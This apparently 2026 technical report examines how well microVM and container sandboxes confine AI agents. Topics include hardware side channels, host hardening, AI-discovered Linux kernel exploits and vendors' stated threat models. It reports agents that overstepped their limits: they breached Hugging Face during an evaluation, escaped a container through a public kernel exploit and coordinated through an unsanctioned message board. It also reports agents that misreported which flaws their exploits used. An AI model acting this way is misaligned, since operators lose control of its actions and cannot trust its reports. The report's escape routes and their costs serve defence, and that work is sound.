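| Clearing predictors, buffers and the first-level cache | Attacks that use what the previous program left behind | Time on every switch | The last-level cache, the interconnect and memory |
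| No merging of identical memory pages | Flush+Reload between guests | More memory | Prime+Probe |
| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits | About an eighth more memory | Several flips close together |

### Disabling SMT and core scheduling

Firecracker's guide strongly recommends turning SMT off on any host that serves several customers. Flatcar, a Linux distribution made for containers, keeps it on by default for compatibility. But Flatcar's instructions for disabling SMT say that software can't fully protect affected Intel processors against L1TF and MDS while SMT is on.

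The 30% figure, from Weissman and colleagues, is an upper limit, and many workloads lose less. At the full 30%, an operator needs about 1.43 times as many hosts (1 ÷ 0.7) for the same work. Some of the attacks they tested worked with SMT off, so the operator still needs the other defences.

Core scheduling is meant to avoid this loss. The operator gives each sandbox a label, and Linux runs two programs on the same core at the same time only if their labels match. If no matching program is ready, one of the core's threads stays idle. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this can remove the need to turn SMT off.

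How much capacity core scheduling preserves, compared with turning SMT off, depends on the size of the sandboxes. A microVM with two busy virtual processors can fill both threads of a core. One with a single virtual processor leaves the other thread idle, and a host full of these loses as much capacity as it would with SMT off. Operators can give several agents the same label so that they can share a core, but then those agents can attack each other.

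Core scheduling doesn't separate a guest from the host's kernel, and L1TF Reloaded exploited that gap. On a processor vulnerable to L1TF, turning SMT off is safer.

### Clearing predictors and caches

If two sandboxes take turns on a core, the host can erase the data one leaves behind before the other starts. For affected Intel processors, Firecracker's guide recommends a kernel setting that empties the first-level cache every time the host switches into a microVM. The setting also turns SMT off, because a program on the core's second thread could otherwise read the data before the host erased it.

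The slowdown depends mainly on how often the host switches. A 32 KB first-level cache holds 512 lines of 64 bytes. If reloading each line takes 14 cycles, refilling the whole cache takes about 7,200 cycles, or 2.4 millionths of a second. A guest that causes 1,000 VM exits a second would lose about 0.24% of its time, and one that causes 50,000 would lose 12%. These figures are illustrative, not measured. They assume a program needs all its old data back, which is rare, and they leave out the time taken to empty the cache. An agent that mostly computes inside its guest should lose little, while one that constantly uses the disk and network will lose more.

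Clearing protects only against leaks through the state that the host clears. The 2024 guide predates VMScape, so an operator who copies the guide's settings on an old kernel lacks the defence against it. A current kernel includes that defence in the guest-to-host group. Clearing can also fail, as interrupt injection and Intel's faulty microcode showed, so operators have to update microcode as well as the kernel.

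Clearing one core's state leaves the channels through the last-level cache and the memory chips open. Stopping Linux from merging identical memory pages, as the guide recommends, prevents Flush+Reload between guests but doesn't close the memory-chip channel.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory commonly stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which explains the extra eighth in the table. If one bit flips, the memory controller can find and correct it. It can detect two flips but not correct them, and the machine usually stops the affected program or crashes. Three or more flips in the same group can go undetected or lead to a wrong correction.

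ECC memory turns most Rowhammer attacks into corrected errors or crashes. It also counts the errors it corrects, so an operator can spot a possible attack from a sudden rise on one host. Hardly any other defence against hardware attacks provides such a warning.

Firecracker's guide recommends DDR4 memory with both ECC and Target Row Refresh, where the chip refreshes the rows next to any row that programs read unusually often. Newer servers use DDR5, but the *Phoenix* attack got past its built-in defences too, so a memory module's listed protections don't prove that an attacker can't flip its bits.

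### One host for each trust level

An operator can also give each trust level its own hosts. A trust level is a group of sandboxes whose owner would accept that any of them might read the others' data. An attacker who uses a kernel escape, a cache attack or Rowhammer on one host then finds no sandboxes from other groups there. This protection doesn't depend on patches, so it also works against flaws that nobody has found.

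Separate hardware costs more because it leaves capacity unused. Suppose an operator has five trust levels, and each needs 1.2 hosts' worth of computing power. Sharing would require six hosts, but separate groups need two hosts each, or ten in total. A large operator wastes a much smaller share of its capacity, because a group that needs 100.2 hosts rounds up to 101. Turning off some defences may offset part of the cost by making hosts faster. The Linux kernel documentation suggests turning off guest-to-guest defences on a host that runs a single virtual machine.

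Operators may need to put two agents of the same customer in different groups if one reads confidential records and the other browses the web. Renting a whole machine separates an operator only from the cloud company's other customers. Vercel rented whole servers from Amazon, which protected Amazon's other customers from PwnEscape, but Vercel's own customers shared those servers.

Separation doesn't protect the host itself. A host needs access to disk images to start sandboxes, and it often holds storage passwords, disk encryption keys and a credential for the system that assigns jobs. An attacker who escapes a sandbox gets all of these, and any password, key or credential that works across the whole fleet can give the attacker direct access to the other trust levels.

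A sandbox's traffic usually passes through a firewall, but its host may be able to reach internal databases, management systems and other hosts that accept connections from its address. An attacker who escapes the sandbox can send traffic from the host and switch off any firewall that runs on it. Operators can reduce this risk by enforcing network rules on separate equipment and giving each host credentials that work only for its own jobs.

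### Making an escape worth less

Keeping credentials off the host limits what an attacker can steal. For example, if an agent needs to call a payment service, the operator can keep the password in a proxy on another machine. The agent sends its request without the password, and the proxy checks the request, adds the password and forwards it. An attacker who takes over the sandbox, or even its host, won't find the password there.

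Unikraft, which sells a competing microVM platform, says its product uses a separate microVM to add secrets to requests, so that the untrusted workload never holds them. This protects the secrets from an agent that stays in its sandbox, but if the second microVM runs on the same host, an attacker who controls the host can read them from its memory. The second microVM has to run on a different machine to protect the secrets from an agent that escapes.

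The attacker can still send requests through the proxy while they control the sandbox or host. The proxy might refuse large payments or limit the number of requests, and the operator can cut off access once someone notices the attack. A stolen password, by contrast, works from anywhere until its owner changes it.

Short sandbox lifetimes limit how long an attacker can work. Agache and colleagues reported that one host could create up to 150 Firecracker microVMs a second, so replacing a sandbox after every job takes little computing time. Frequent replacement makes slow attacks such as L1TF Reloaded much harder, but an attack through a flaw like Januscape may need far less time. Attackers who can start new sandboxes on the same host may also continue where they stopped, because some of what they learn, such as the host kernel's location in memory, stays true until the host restarts.

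Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove an attacker who has already reached the host, so hosts need limited lifetimes too. If a host runs 300 one-hour jobs at a time, each with its own secret, an attacker who stays for a day sees 7,200 secrets, and one who stays for 30 days sees 216,000. Reinstalling the host every night from a clean image kept on another machine limits the loss to about a day's secrets, unless the attacker has altered the host's firmware or returns through the same flaw. Nightly reinstallation also shortens *w*, because each host gets a patched kernel within a day of the operator adding it to the image.

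### Formally verified kernels

Even with all these measures, the host's kernel may contain unknown flaws. Formal verification is meant to rule them out by mathematical proof. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel that handles only basic tasks such as memory, scheduling and messages between programs, and leaves drivers and network code to ordinary programs.

In 2009, seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 9,000 lines of C behave exactly as a formal specification describes. The proof took about 20 person-years. It rules out use-after-free errors, out-of-bounds writes and similar mistakes in the verified code. Later proofs showed that a kernel meeting this specification lets a program read or change only what the system's configuration allows.

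Few operators could simply replace Linux with seL4 under their agents. The agents' tools need Linux, so each sandbox would still be a guest with its own Linux kernel, a VMM and emulated devices, none of which seL4's proofs cover. But a flaw in them would do less damage. Network code on seL4 runs as an ordinary program, so an error like PwnEscape would give an attacker control of that program and the traffic passing through it, but not of the kernel. The proofs also apply only to particular configurations. They have long excluded x86 virtualisation and running the kernel on several cores, and most agent hosts use both.

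The proofs assume that the processor and memory behave as documented, that the code that starts the machine and a small amount of hand-written assembly code are correct, and that devices can't write to memory they have no permission to use. Rowhammer and L1TF both break the first assumption. With Rowhammer, a bit in memory changes although no program wrote to it, and with L1TF, the processor passes on data that the page tables forbid access to.

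Even on hardware that follows its documentation, the proof that seL4 keeps data confidential covers information that moves through memory and kernel calls, but not what a program learns by timing its own reads. seL4's researchers have worked on "time protection", in which the kernel divides the shared cache between programs and clears each core's private state when it switches between them. To do this completely, the kernel needs a way to reset every buffer and predictor that affects timing, and common processors don't offer one. An operator who runs agents on seL4 still has to turn SMT off, clear whatever state current processors allow, and use separate machines for sandboxes that must not share data.

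## Has AI made these flaws cheap to find?

Patching protects a host only against published flaws. To use an unpublished one, an attacker must find it and write a working exploit, which has been expensive. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a single Linux kernel privilege escalation, and another contest, TyphoonPWN, has paid $70,000. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had produced hundreds of such exploits for $1,279 each.

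Models had found kernel flaws before. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes using OpenAI's o3 to find one in Linux's file-sharing code in 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that by June 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives defenders access to the company's security models, had produced 24 privilege escalation exploits for Linux.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

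OpenAI ran the search in mid-October on the latest kernel, using a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) summarises the company's post. One group of agents picked out security-relevant code that users with few privileges can reach, which came to about 7% of the kernel, or 2.8 million lines. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

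A third group tried to trigger each flaw in isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours. Most of the others needed extra permissions, a difficult race condition or another special trigger, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞* (2026). OpenAI attributed only 3.1% to mistaken analysis.

Another group of agents then tried to exploit the most promising flaws on a standard desktop system with its usual protections on. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root, and 291 that leaked information. Some of the root exploits used the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct ones. Agents also wrote a patch for each, and security researchers review every exploit and patch before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers. Most of the thousands of kernel CVEs published in 2026 came with much weaker evidence that anyone could exploit them.

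The agents' own reports were not always accurate. In an early run, they claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. All 20 still gained root, so the mistake affected the count of flaws more than the danger. OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

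### What a root exploit costs

In the October run, finding a possible flaw cost much less than proving that an attacker could use it. The run used $1,213,430 in OpenAI API credits. IT之家 puts the discovery stage at $316,500, or about $137 for each of the 2,308 candidates. Developing the exploits cost $775,900, or about $818 for each distinct flaw.

OpenAI had run a similar search in July, and ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives the exact cost of that search. OpenAI also tested its agents on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google bounty programme that uses a hardened kernel with less code exposed to attackers.

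| Run | Distinct flaws exploited for root | API cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October 2026, newer security model | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,279 |
| Hardened kernelCTF system | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

The cost of finding each flaw fell by 59% between July and October, although developers had spent those three months fixing kernel flaws. On the hardened system, each flaw cost only about a quarter more to find than in the October run. Hardening may therefore remove many flaws without making the remaining ones much harder to find. But the kernelCTF run was far smaller, and the cost per flaw would probably have risen once the agents had found the easier ones.

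These costs exclude the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its results. OpenAI also estimates that the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million at contest prices, but this is unrealistic because contests buy only a few exploits and are unlikely to pay the same for hundreds at once. The comparison with Google's kernelCTF programme is more informative. The programme had accepted 26 previously unknown privilege escalations in 2026, and OpenAI's agents produced 21 in under five days, though Google had not confirmed that it would accept them.

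### How much can outsiders check?

OpenAI published these results about its own model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 4 November and announced the model the next day. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says that the report reads like "guerilla marketing" but that the results deserve attention.

OpenAI withheld details of the exploits for safety reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the run, but they can check the fixes, which are public. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, the main version of Linux contained fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, or about 6%. Another 43 had patches waiting for acceptance, and people were reporting or discussing 299 in public.

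Some press accounts overstate this progress. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, says OpenAI reported all the vulnerabilities and that their owners had patched them. OpenAI's own figures contradict this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that the company had disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers.

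The same article says 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Subtracting the 61 fixed flaws and the 299 under discussion from 948 also gives 588, so OpenAI probably counted a flaw as unknown if nobody else had fixed or reported it. That would mean other people had independently found 38% of the flaws.

### From root to the host

Each of the 948 exploits gives root on a machine where the attacker can already run a program. For code in a container, that machine is the host, but the tests used an ordinary desktop account, which often has access to features that a default container blocks. The published totals do not show how many of the flaws are reachable from inside a container. Even if only 1% were, an attacker would have about nine ways to escape the container.

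In a microVM, the same exploits would give an agent control of only the guest kernel. OpenAI recommends isolation tools such as Firecracker and gVisor for this reason. It warns that an ordinary account on an unpatched system should count as "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor".

On SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can break out of containers, frontier models could exploit known container weaknesses. Evidence about virtual machines is scarcer, but it also suggests that models can find escapes. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), the security company Trail of Bits described a test in which one of its engineers asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a QEMU virtual machine on his Linux computer. The model succeeded three times.

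The first escape used recently published flaws in the host's kernel. The engineer then installed every available update. The model escaped again, using published flaws whose fixes had not reached the distribution's packages, or that nobody had classified as security problems. After he rebuilt QEMU and the libraries it depends on from their latest source code, the model found several zero-days. It worked for hours without help and abandoned approaches that failed.

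The test involved one computer and QEMU, which has far more emulated devices than Firecracker. Trail of Bits also had early access to the model as a partner in Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for fixing open-source software. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports a similar result from OpenAI's controlled tests, in which agents combined flaws to escape virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI says it used the findings to patch software and tighten network restrictions.

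The only specific price for an attack across a virtual machine's boundary comes from PwnEscape, the flaw in the host's network code. Its discoverers say they needed three days and less than $700 of GPT-5.6 Sol use, with people steering the model. That figure excludes their own time and covers one successful attempt. OpenAI's $1,279 average includes its agents' failures, but nobody has published how many similar attempts on virtual machines found nothing. If, hypothetically, only one attempt in 20 succeeded, each success would cost $14,000 in model use. That is still far below Google's $250,000 reward for a full KVM escape, although PwnEscape's discoverers did not achieve a full escape in production.

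Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model also wrote privilege escalation exploits for Linux and other operating systems without human help. Many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old, and over 99% of its findings were still unpatched when Anthropic published its account. Anthropic reported Firecracker's PCI flaw, so one of its models may well have helped find a flaw in a VMM too.

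*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini as saying he has found several remotely exploitable kernel flaws, a kind he had never found before using these models. A microVM guest can often send network traffic to its host, so it could use such a flaw to attack the host, but only if the host runs the affected service.

OpenAI's search covered only kernel code, so it offers no evidence about processor attacks. Models might speed up parts of those attacks, such as figuring out how a particular cloud's kernel arranges its data. The attacker would still have to take measurements on the right hardware, which took most of the 14 hours in L1TF Reloaded.

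### What an agent in a sandbox lacks

OpenAI's agents could test exploits on machines they were free to crash. A sandboxed agent that crashes its host ends its own work and may alert the operator. In a microVM, the agent may not know which kernel or VMM the host runs. Its budget is also usually small, and $1,279 is far more than most coding jobs cost.

The model may refuse to look for an escape. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models often refuse security work even for defenders. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would exploit a service outside its assigned task. The model left the service alone in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and in all tests with them. Without the instructions, an operator could still expect about seven violations in every 10,000 such opportunities. OpenAI ran this test on its own model,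 and the target was a neighbouring service rather than the sandbox.

Limits on each agent matter less when many agents work together. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. If each had spent $5 on a shared search, the total would have been $6,000, enough to find about four kernel flaws at OpenAI's October price.

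These limits don't apply to an attacker who prepares an exploit elsewhere. Attackers can search the source code for flaws on their own machines, test an exploit there, and then hide it in a package or a prompt injection, so that the sandboxed agent only has to run it. OpenAI's results are therefore better evidence of what exploits outsiders might bring into a sandbox than of what an agent could find from inside.

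### What agents used in real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the agents exploited a zero-day in a package registry proxy, the server that supplied software packages to their test environment. They gained further privileges and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other zero-days to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

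SecurityWeek reports that the zero-day in OpenAI's environment was in Artifactory, JFrog's package manager. The agents needed access to this server to install software, so a flawless hypervisor would not have prevented the first step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* adds that some of the credentials had leaked online. OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

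Agents did use a kernel flaw in a separate incident on 19 July, but it was already public. The flaw was CVE-2026-53362, the IPv6 flaw that CISA later added to its catalogue. The agents noticed that their container's host ran a vulnerable kernel, adapted a published exploit and gained root on the host. They could then move through the connected environment.

A patched kernel would have stopped this exploit, and a microVM around each job would probably have confined it to the guest. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities 39 days after the incident, so operators who waited for that listing before patching would have acted too late.

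The published accounts of these incidents don't describe a kernel zero-day or a processor side channel. They don't completely rule out either, because OpenAI's first disclosure doesn't name the flaws behind every privilege escalation, and a side channel would leave few traces. But the agents had easier routes. The isolated agents could communicate through a message board, so they didn't need a covert channel in a cache. The Cowork upload needed only a permitted network connection.

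Operators should therefore give at least as much attention to the services that agents can reach, and the credentials stored near them, as to the hypervisor. But agents may turn to kernel flaws more often as operators close the simpler routes and exploits become easier to develop. The July container escape shows that agents will use a published kernel exploit when one suits the system they are in.

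### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders can use the same models, and a fix they contribute to Linux eventually protects every host that installs it. According to OpenAI, engineers at Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up an automated testing lab in less than a day, and they estimate that doing it by hand would have taken at least several weeks. They also built a system that searches code for variants of known flaws.

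Such searches could have helped with KVM, where both Januscape and CVE-2026-99312 remained after incomplete fixes for related errors. IT之家 reports that some of the patches OpenAI's agents wrote exposed problems in fixes by human experts. The agents' first patches also had faults, including missed variants, and improved only after several rounds of revision.

If other people independently found 38% of the flaws OpenAI found, attackers can't assume that a zero-day will stay secret for long, and defenders who find a flaw may not be the first to do so.

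Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. In the ten days of OpenAI's analysis, Linux developers fixed 61 of the flaws. At that rate, the other 887 would take about five months, although OpenAI was sending the most serious ones first. Attackers can also learn from published fixes where to look. OpenAI also tested how often its models could exploit a flaw they had been told about. Help Net Security reports that the success rate rose from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber to 48.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

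Disclosures are increasing well beyond Linux. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) cites Google's count of 10,740 newly published vulnerabilities in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January. Defenders finding more flaws would also raise these numbers, so the increase doesn't show that attackers are winning.

People also disagree about who should have access to the models. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers and argues in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that trusted defenders should get strong tools before attackers use AI on a large scale. Some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak's defender tier hold them back, while attackers can download open-weight models and run them with the safeguards removed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI predicted that many outside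 models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. If so, restricting access gives defenders only a temporary lead.

In the long run, defenders could gain more if they fix flaws faster than developers add new ones. There is little sign of that in Linux yet. The October search found more than five times as many exploitable flaws as the July search, though it used a better model and more than twice the budget.

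For now, easier discovery mainly gives operators less time to patch. Suppose the number of published flaws that let code escape a host's virtual machines rises from four a year to 40. By the earlier formula, a host that takes 14 days to patch would be exposed 78% of the time instead of 14%. Patching within two days would reduce this to 20%.

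## How do existing sandboxes state what they do not protect against?

When a new flaw appears, operators have to work out from what their sandbox's makers publish whether it was meant to stop that flaw. gVisor's developers describe their defences in the project's security model and in its *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy. Firecracker has a README (the project's front page), a guide to setting up hosts and the 2020 paper. Docker has a security page for its sandboxes, and Anthropic compares several kinds of sandbox in its deployment guide. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who measured five products, also list the attacks they left out.

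| Source | Attacker | Boundary | Left out | Operator's duties | Host kernel flaws | Side channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Code with root in the sandbox | The Sentry and the Linux restrictions around it | Hardware attacks, unsafe configurations | Update kernel and firmware, limit resources, set network rules | Named as the main threat | Named and excluded |
| Firecracker | Customers running arbitrary code | The microVM and the jailer | Hardware behaviour it cannot control | Configure and update the host | Known ones listed | Named and left to the host |
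| Docker | An agent with root in its microVM | The microVM | Whatever the user shares with the agent | Review changed files, trim network rules | Not named | Not named |
| Anthropic | Prompt injection or model error | Depends on the sandbox chosen | Kernel escapes from lighter sandboxes | Choose a sandbox, set it up correctly | Named for sandboxes that share the kernel | Not named |
| Andronchik and Lokhmakov | Untrusted code on an operator's own servers | The sandbox's engine | Other tenants, control systems | Find other evidence for other threats | Unpublished ones excluded | Excluded |

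### Who the attacker is

gVisor's policy is the most precise about the attacker. It defines seven starting positions, from someone who can only send network traffic into the sandbox to someone who already controls the host. An agent with administrator rights is "SandboxRoot". If an attacker also supplied the files from which the sandbox starts, the position is "SandboxImage". In both cases, gVisor's developers treat an escape as their responsibility, provided the flaw is specific to gVisor. They do not if the attacker also controls the sandbox's configuration, because such an attacker could simply give the sandbox access to the host's files.

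Anthropic's guide names two causes of harm, prompt injection and model error, but does not describe the attacker's skills or starting position. Readers therefore can't tell whether it covers someone who prepares a KVM exploit elsewhere and hides it in a package for the agent to run.

### Exclusions stated outright

gVisor's developers write in its security model: "In general, gVisor does not provide protection against hardware side channels." They say this is true even when gVisor uses virtualisation hardware, but add that gVisor may hinder attacks that need direct access to the host's system calls. Branch Target Reuse could be an example, because the attacker has to load packet filters into the host's kernel through system calls.

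gVisor's reporting policy is to generally assign a CVE number only if a flaw crosses the sandbox's boundary, the attacker did not start with control of the sandbox's configuration, and the same flaw would not occur in another kind of sandbox. For example, if an operator turns on host networking and an attacker then exploits Linux's network code, gVisor's developers consider that a Linux flaw. They also don't count taking over the Sentry as an escape, because the attacker still has to get past the Linux restrictions around it.

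gVisor is meant to protect the host from flaws in the host's kernel. But under the policy's third condition, a kernel flaw that can be exploited through gVisor just as it can from an ordinary container would apparently not count as a gVisor flaw. An operator who watches only for gVisor's CVEs could miss it.

The policy also has no clear category for reading memory. "HostLeak" covers files and information about them. "Lateral" means running code in another sandbox, although one of the policy's examples applies it to reading another sandbox's files. A side channel that steals a key from another sandbox's memory fits neither definition. The third condition would usually exclude such a leak anyway, because it would also affect ordinary containers.

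gVisor's marketing makes a broader promise. The project's home page, gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, advertises protection against "unpatched host kernel CVEs", while the security model tells operators to keep the host's kernel up to date. The developers' record of 24 flaws blocked out of 25 gives the advertisement some support. But an operator who takes it as permission to delay updates will also delay the kernel's defences against side channels.

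Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs containers inside small virtual machines, using QEMU, Firecracker or another VMM. Its *threat model* is more direct about the host's kernel than most descriptions of virtual machines. The developers warn that all the guests on a host rely on the same kernel, so a process in one guest could exploit a kernel flaw to affect the whole system. This warning covers both Januscape and PwnEscape.

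### A comparative study and the AI Security Institute's scale

Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe their threat model as T0.H2.N2 on UK AISI's scale for sandboxes. The letters stand for tools, host and network, and the numbers give the level for each. T0 presumably means no limit on the tools a model may use, since the code in the study can run anything.

UK AISI created the scale to classify isolation, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov use the scale's code to describe a situation where one operator runs untrusted code on infrastructure it trusts. They give all five products the same code, including Daytona's privileged containers, so it does not show how much isolation each product achieves.

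A single level for the host also can't show the differences between attacks such as Copy Fail, Januscape and VMScape, which all threaten the host but need different defences. The researchers therefore list in words what they exclude: hostile customers on a shared service, side channels, attacks on the system that manages the sandboxes, and live exploitation of unpublished flaws. They tell operators who face other threats to look for other evidence.

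The researchers did not replay published exploits either. They argue that a replay tests one exploit rather than a class of flaws, and that most attempts would fail because of the sandbox's architecture. Their results therefore can't show how Firecracker would fare against something like PwnEscape, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

### An exclusion written as a duty

According to Firecracker's README, the security of a microVM "depends on a well configured Linux host operating system", and the production guide describes a suitable configuration. This advice makes the operator responsible for the host's kernel, the processor's microcode and the memory chips.

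An older version of the guide shows how much work this involves. Besides the settings for SMT, L1TF and Rowhammer, Firecracker's developers ask operators to check that page-table isolation is on. This protects against Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's memory from the page tables that programs use. They also advise against letting the host swap memory to disk when memory runs short, because guests' data can remain on the disk. For many settings, the guide supplies a command that prints "OK" if the defence is on. These commands can all print "OK" on a host that is still exposed to attacks published after the guide was written.

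The same guide mentions, under known kernel issues, that guests on Arm hosts can read the host's real hardware counter. Firecracker's developers think Linux's developers deliberately chose speed over the ability to control such reads. A precise clock helps with timing attacks, but a reader could easily take the entry for a minor compatibility note.

In *docs*, a revision of the guide's advice on side channels, Manwaring states more explicitly that "Firecracker itself has no control over many lower-level software and hardware behaviors". He assumes that each Firecracker process belongs to one customer who can run arbitrary code. According to its full title, the revision adds back the advice to disable SMT, so the advice must have been missing for a time. An operator who set up a host during that period could have followed the guide and left SMT on.

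### What the 2020 paper promised

According to the README and the guide, protection against side channels is up to the host, but Agache and colleagues seem to promise more in the 2020 paper. They say functions from different customers must be able to share hardware safely, "protected against privilege escalation, information disclosure, covert channels, and other risks". They also say they wanted strong protection against side-channel attacks on the processor.

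Weissman and colleagues treated this as a claim about Firecracker and challenged it. In the Firecracker paper, however, the sentence is in a list of properties that an ideal replacement would have for the old isolation system in AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' functions. The list comes before the description of Firecracker, and its authors acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that no single layer could stop every side channel.

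Both readings are understandable because "Firecracker" can mean either the VMM alone or the VMM running on hosts that Amazon configures, patches and protects in other ways. An operator who downloads Firecracker gets only the VMM. The 2020 requirement describes what Amazon wanted from the complete service, and the guide lists some of what other operators have to add.

Even Amazon's introduction to Firecracker on the AWS Open Source Blog makes these additions easy to miss. It mentions the jailer for production use, but its example gives an ordinary user access to KVM and starts Firecracker directly. That is reasonable for a first trial, but a product built from the example would have a much weaker sandbox than the one Agache and colleagues described.

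The phrase "well configured" also doesn't account for zero-days. Before anyone knew about PwnEscape, a host could have followed every recommendation in the guide and still been vulnerable. If that host counts as well configured, it met Firecracker's condition and could still leak memory to a guest; otherwise, no operator using the affected network code could have met the condition.

### Silence

Docker gives the fullest account of what its sandbox shares with the host. It warns, for instance, that `git diff`, the command developers normally use to review changes, doesn't show changes to Git hooks. The default network rules include `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools. If a user registers a local one, it runs outside the microVM, on the host, with the host's permissions.

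Supported agents also share a "skills" folder of instructions and scripts. If one sandbox can write to this folder, the agent inside it can change a script that an agent in another sandbox later uses. Docker warns that sandboxes sharing the folder are inside the same trust boundary. But Docker describes the default mount as read-only in one passage and as read-write unless the user opts out in another, so users have to check the actual setting.

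Docker says nothing comparable about flaws in the hypervisor, the host's kernel or the processor. It writes that "the VM boundary prevents the agent from reaching anything on your host" except what the user explicitly shares. It also says a sandbox shares no memory with the host. That is true of the memory that software allows the guest to use, but the guest and host still use the same memory chips and caches. Docker lists the other exceptions so carefully that a reader could easily assume the list is complete.

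Anthropic's guide doesn't mention side channels. It does warn that a kernel flaw "could theoretically enable escape" from its lightest sandbox, which shares the host's kernel. "Theoretically" understates the risk now that OpenAI's agents have escaped a container through a published kernel flaw. For virtual machines, the guide warns about the hypervisor and the emulated devices.

Anthropic's grade of "Excellent (with correct setup)" also depends on the operator. The guide lists more than ten settings for a hardened container. For Firecracker, it describes how to route network traffic but does not mention the jailer, SMT or updates to the host's kernel. An operator could follow all of the guide's advice on Firecracker and still fall short of what Firecracker's developers consider a correct setup.

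Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes untrusted code in containers as a possible risk to the kernel of the customer's nodes, the machines on which Kubernetes runs containers. The product uses gVisor and microVMs to keep the code away from that kernel. Google Cloud says gVisor protects against "entire classes of common linux vulnerabilities", which is too general for a customer to tell whether a particular flaw is covered.

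A node is usually a virtual machine itself, so protecting its kernel is separate from protecting Google's customers from one another. Google may also take responsibility for flaws that gVisor's developers do not. For example, according to gVisor's policy, one version of GKE Sandbox adds its own restrictions on how customers configure sandboxes. A way around these restrictions could be a flaw in Google's service but not in gVisor.

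### Applying the statements to known flaws

The table applies four of these statements to three flaws from 2026 and one from 2025, VMScape. "Inside" means a reader could conclude that the sandbox should stop the attack.

| Flaw | gVisor | Firecracker | Docker Sandboxes | Anthropic, on virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, in the kernel's encryption interface | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
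| Januscape, in KVM | Unlikely to arise | Unclear | Inside, if read literally | Covered by a warning |
| PwnEscape, in the host's network code | Unclear | Unclear | Inside, if read literally | Unclear |
| VMScape, in the processor | Outside | Outside, according to the guide | Inside, if read literally | Unclear |

Copy Fail is easy to classify because all four sandboxes keep the program's system calls from reaching the host's kernel. Januscape is unlikely to arise in gVisor because gVisor does not give the program a virtual machine inside which it could run another.

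PwnEscape is the hardest flaw to match to a stated limit. gVisor's home page suggests protection against flaws in the host's kernel, but its reporting policy leaves flaws in Linux itself to the Linux developers. Anthropic warns about hypervisors and emulated devices, but PwnEscape was in neither. Still, an operator who followed Anthropic's advice on virtual machines would probably have been safe. Anthropic recommends giving the guest no external network interface and sending its traffic to a proxy on the host through vsock, a direct channel between the two. The guest then has no virtual network card to send the malformed packets through. Anthropic presents this as a way to control where data goes, so a reader couldn't have known that it also blocks a way to attack the kernel.

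Docker's unqualified promise, read literally, covers all four flaws. Docker wrote the page for developers deciding whether to let an agent work on their computer. Many of them have no reason to know that Docker can't guarantee that hypervisors and processors are free of flaws, though few security engineers would believe such a guarantee.

### Why vendors keep it short

Most Docker users would gain little from a long list of hardware attacks. On a developer's own machine, an altered build script is a more likely problem than a processor attack, and there is usually no other customer's sandbox to spy on. Anthropic similarly says that a developer with a laptop and a company handling many customers' data need different levels of security.

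Detailed lists also go out of date. Manwaring notes that researchers regularly find new side channels and refers readers to the latest Linux kernel documentation. Firecracker's developers can't inspect the hosts where other people run it, so they have to leave part of the work to those operators. Isolation also has no agreed unit. Agache and colleagues could set numerical targets for memory and speed but wrote that isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative".

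Competition may also discourage such warnings, because a company that tells customers about hypervisor flaws could lose business to one that uses the same hypervisor and doesn't mention the risk.

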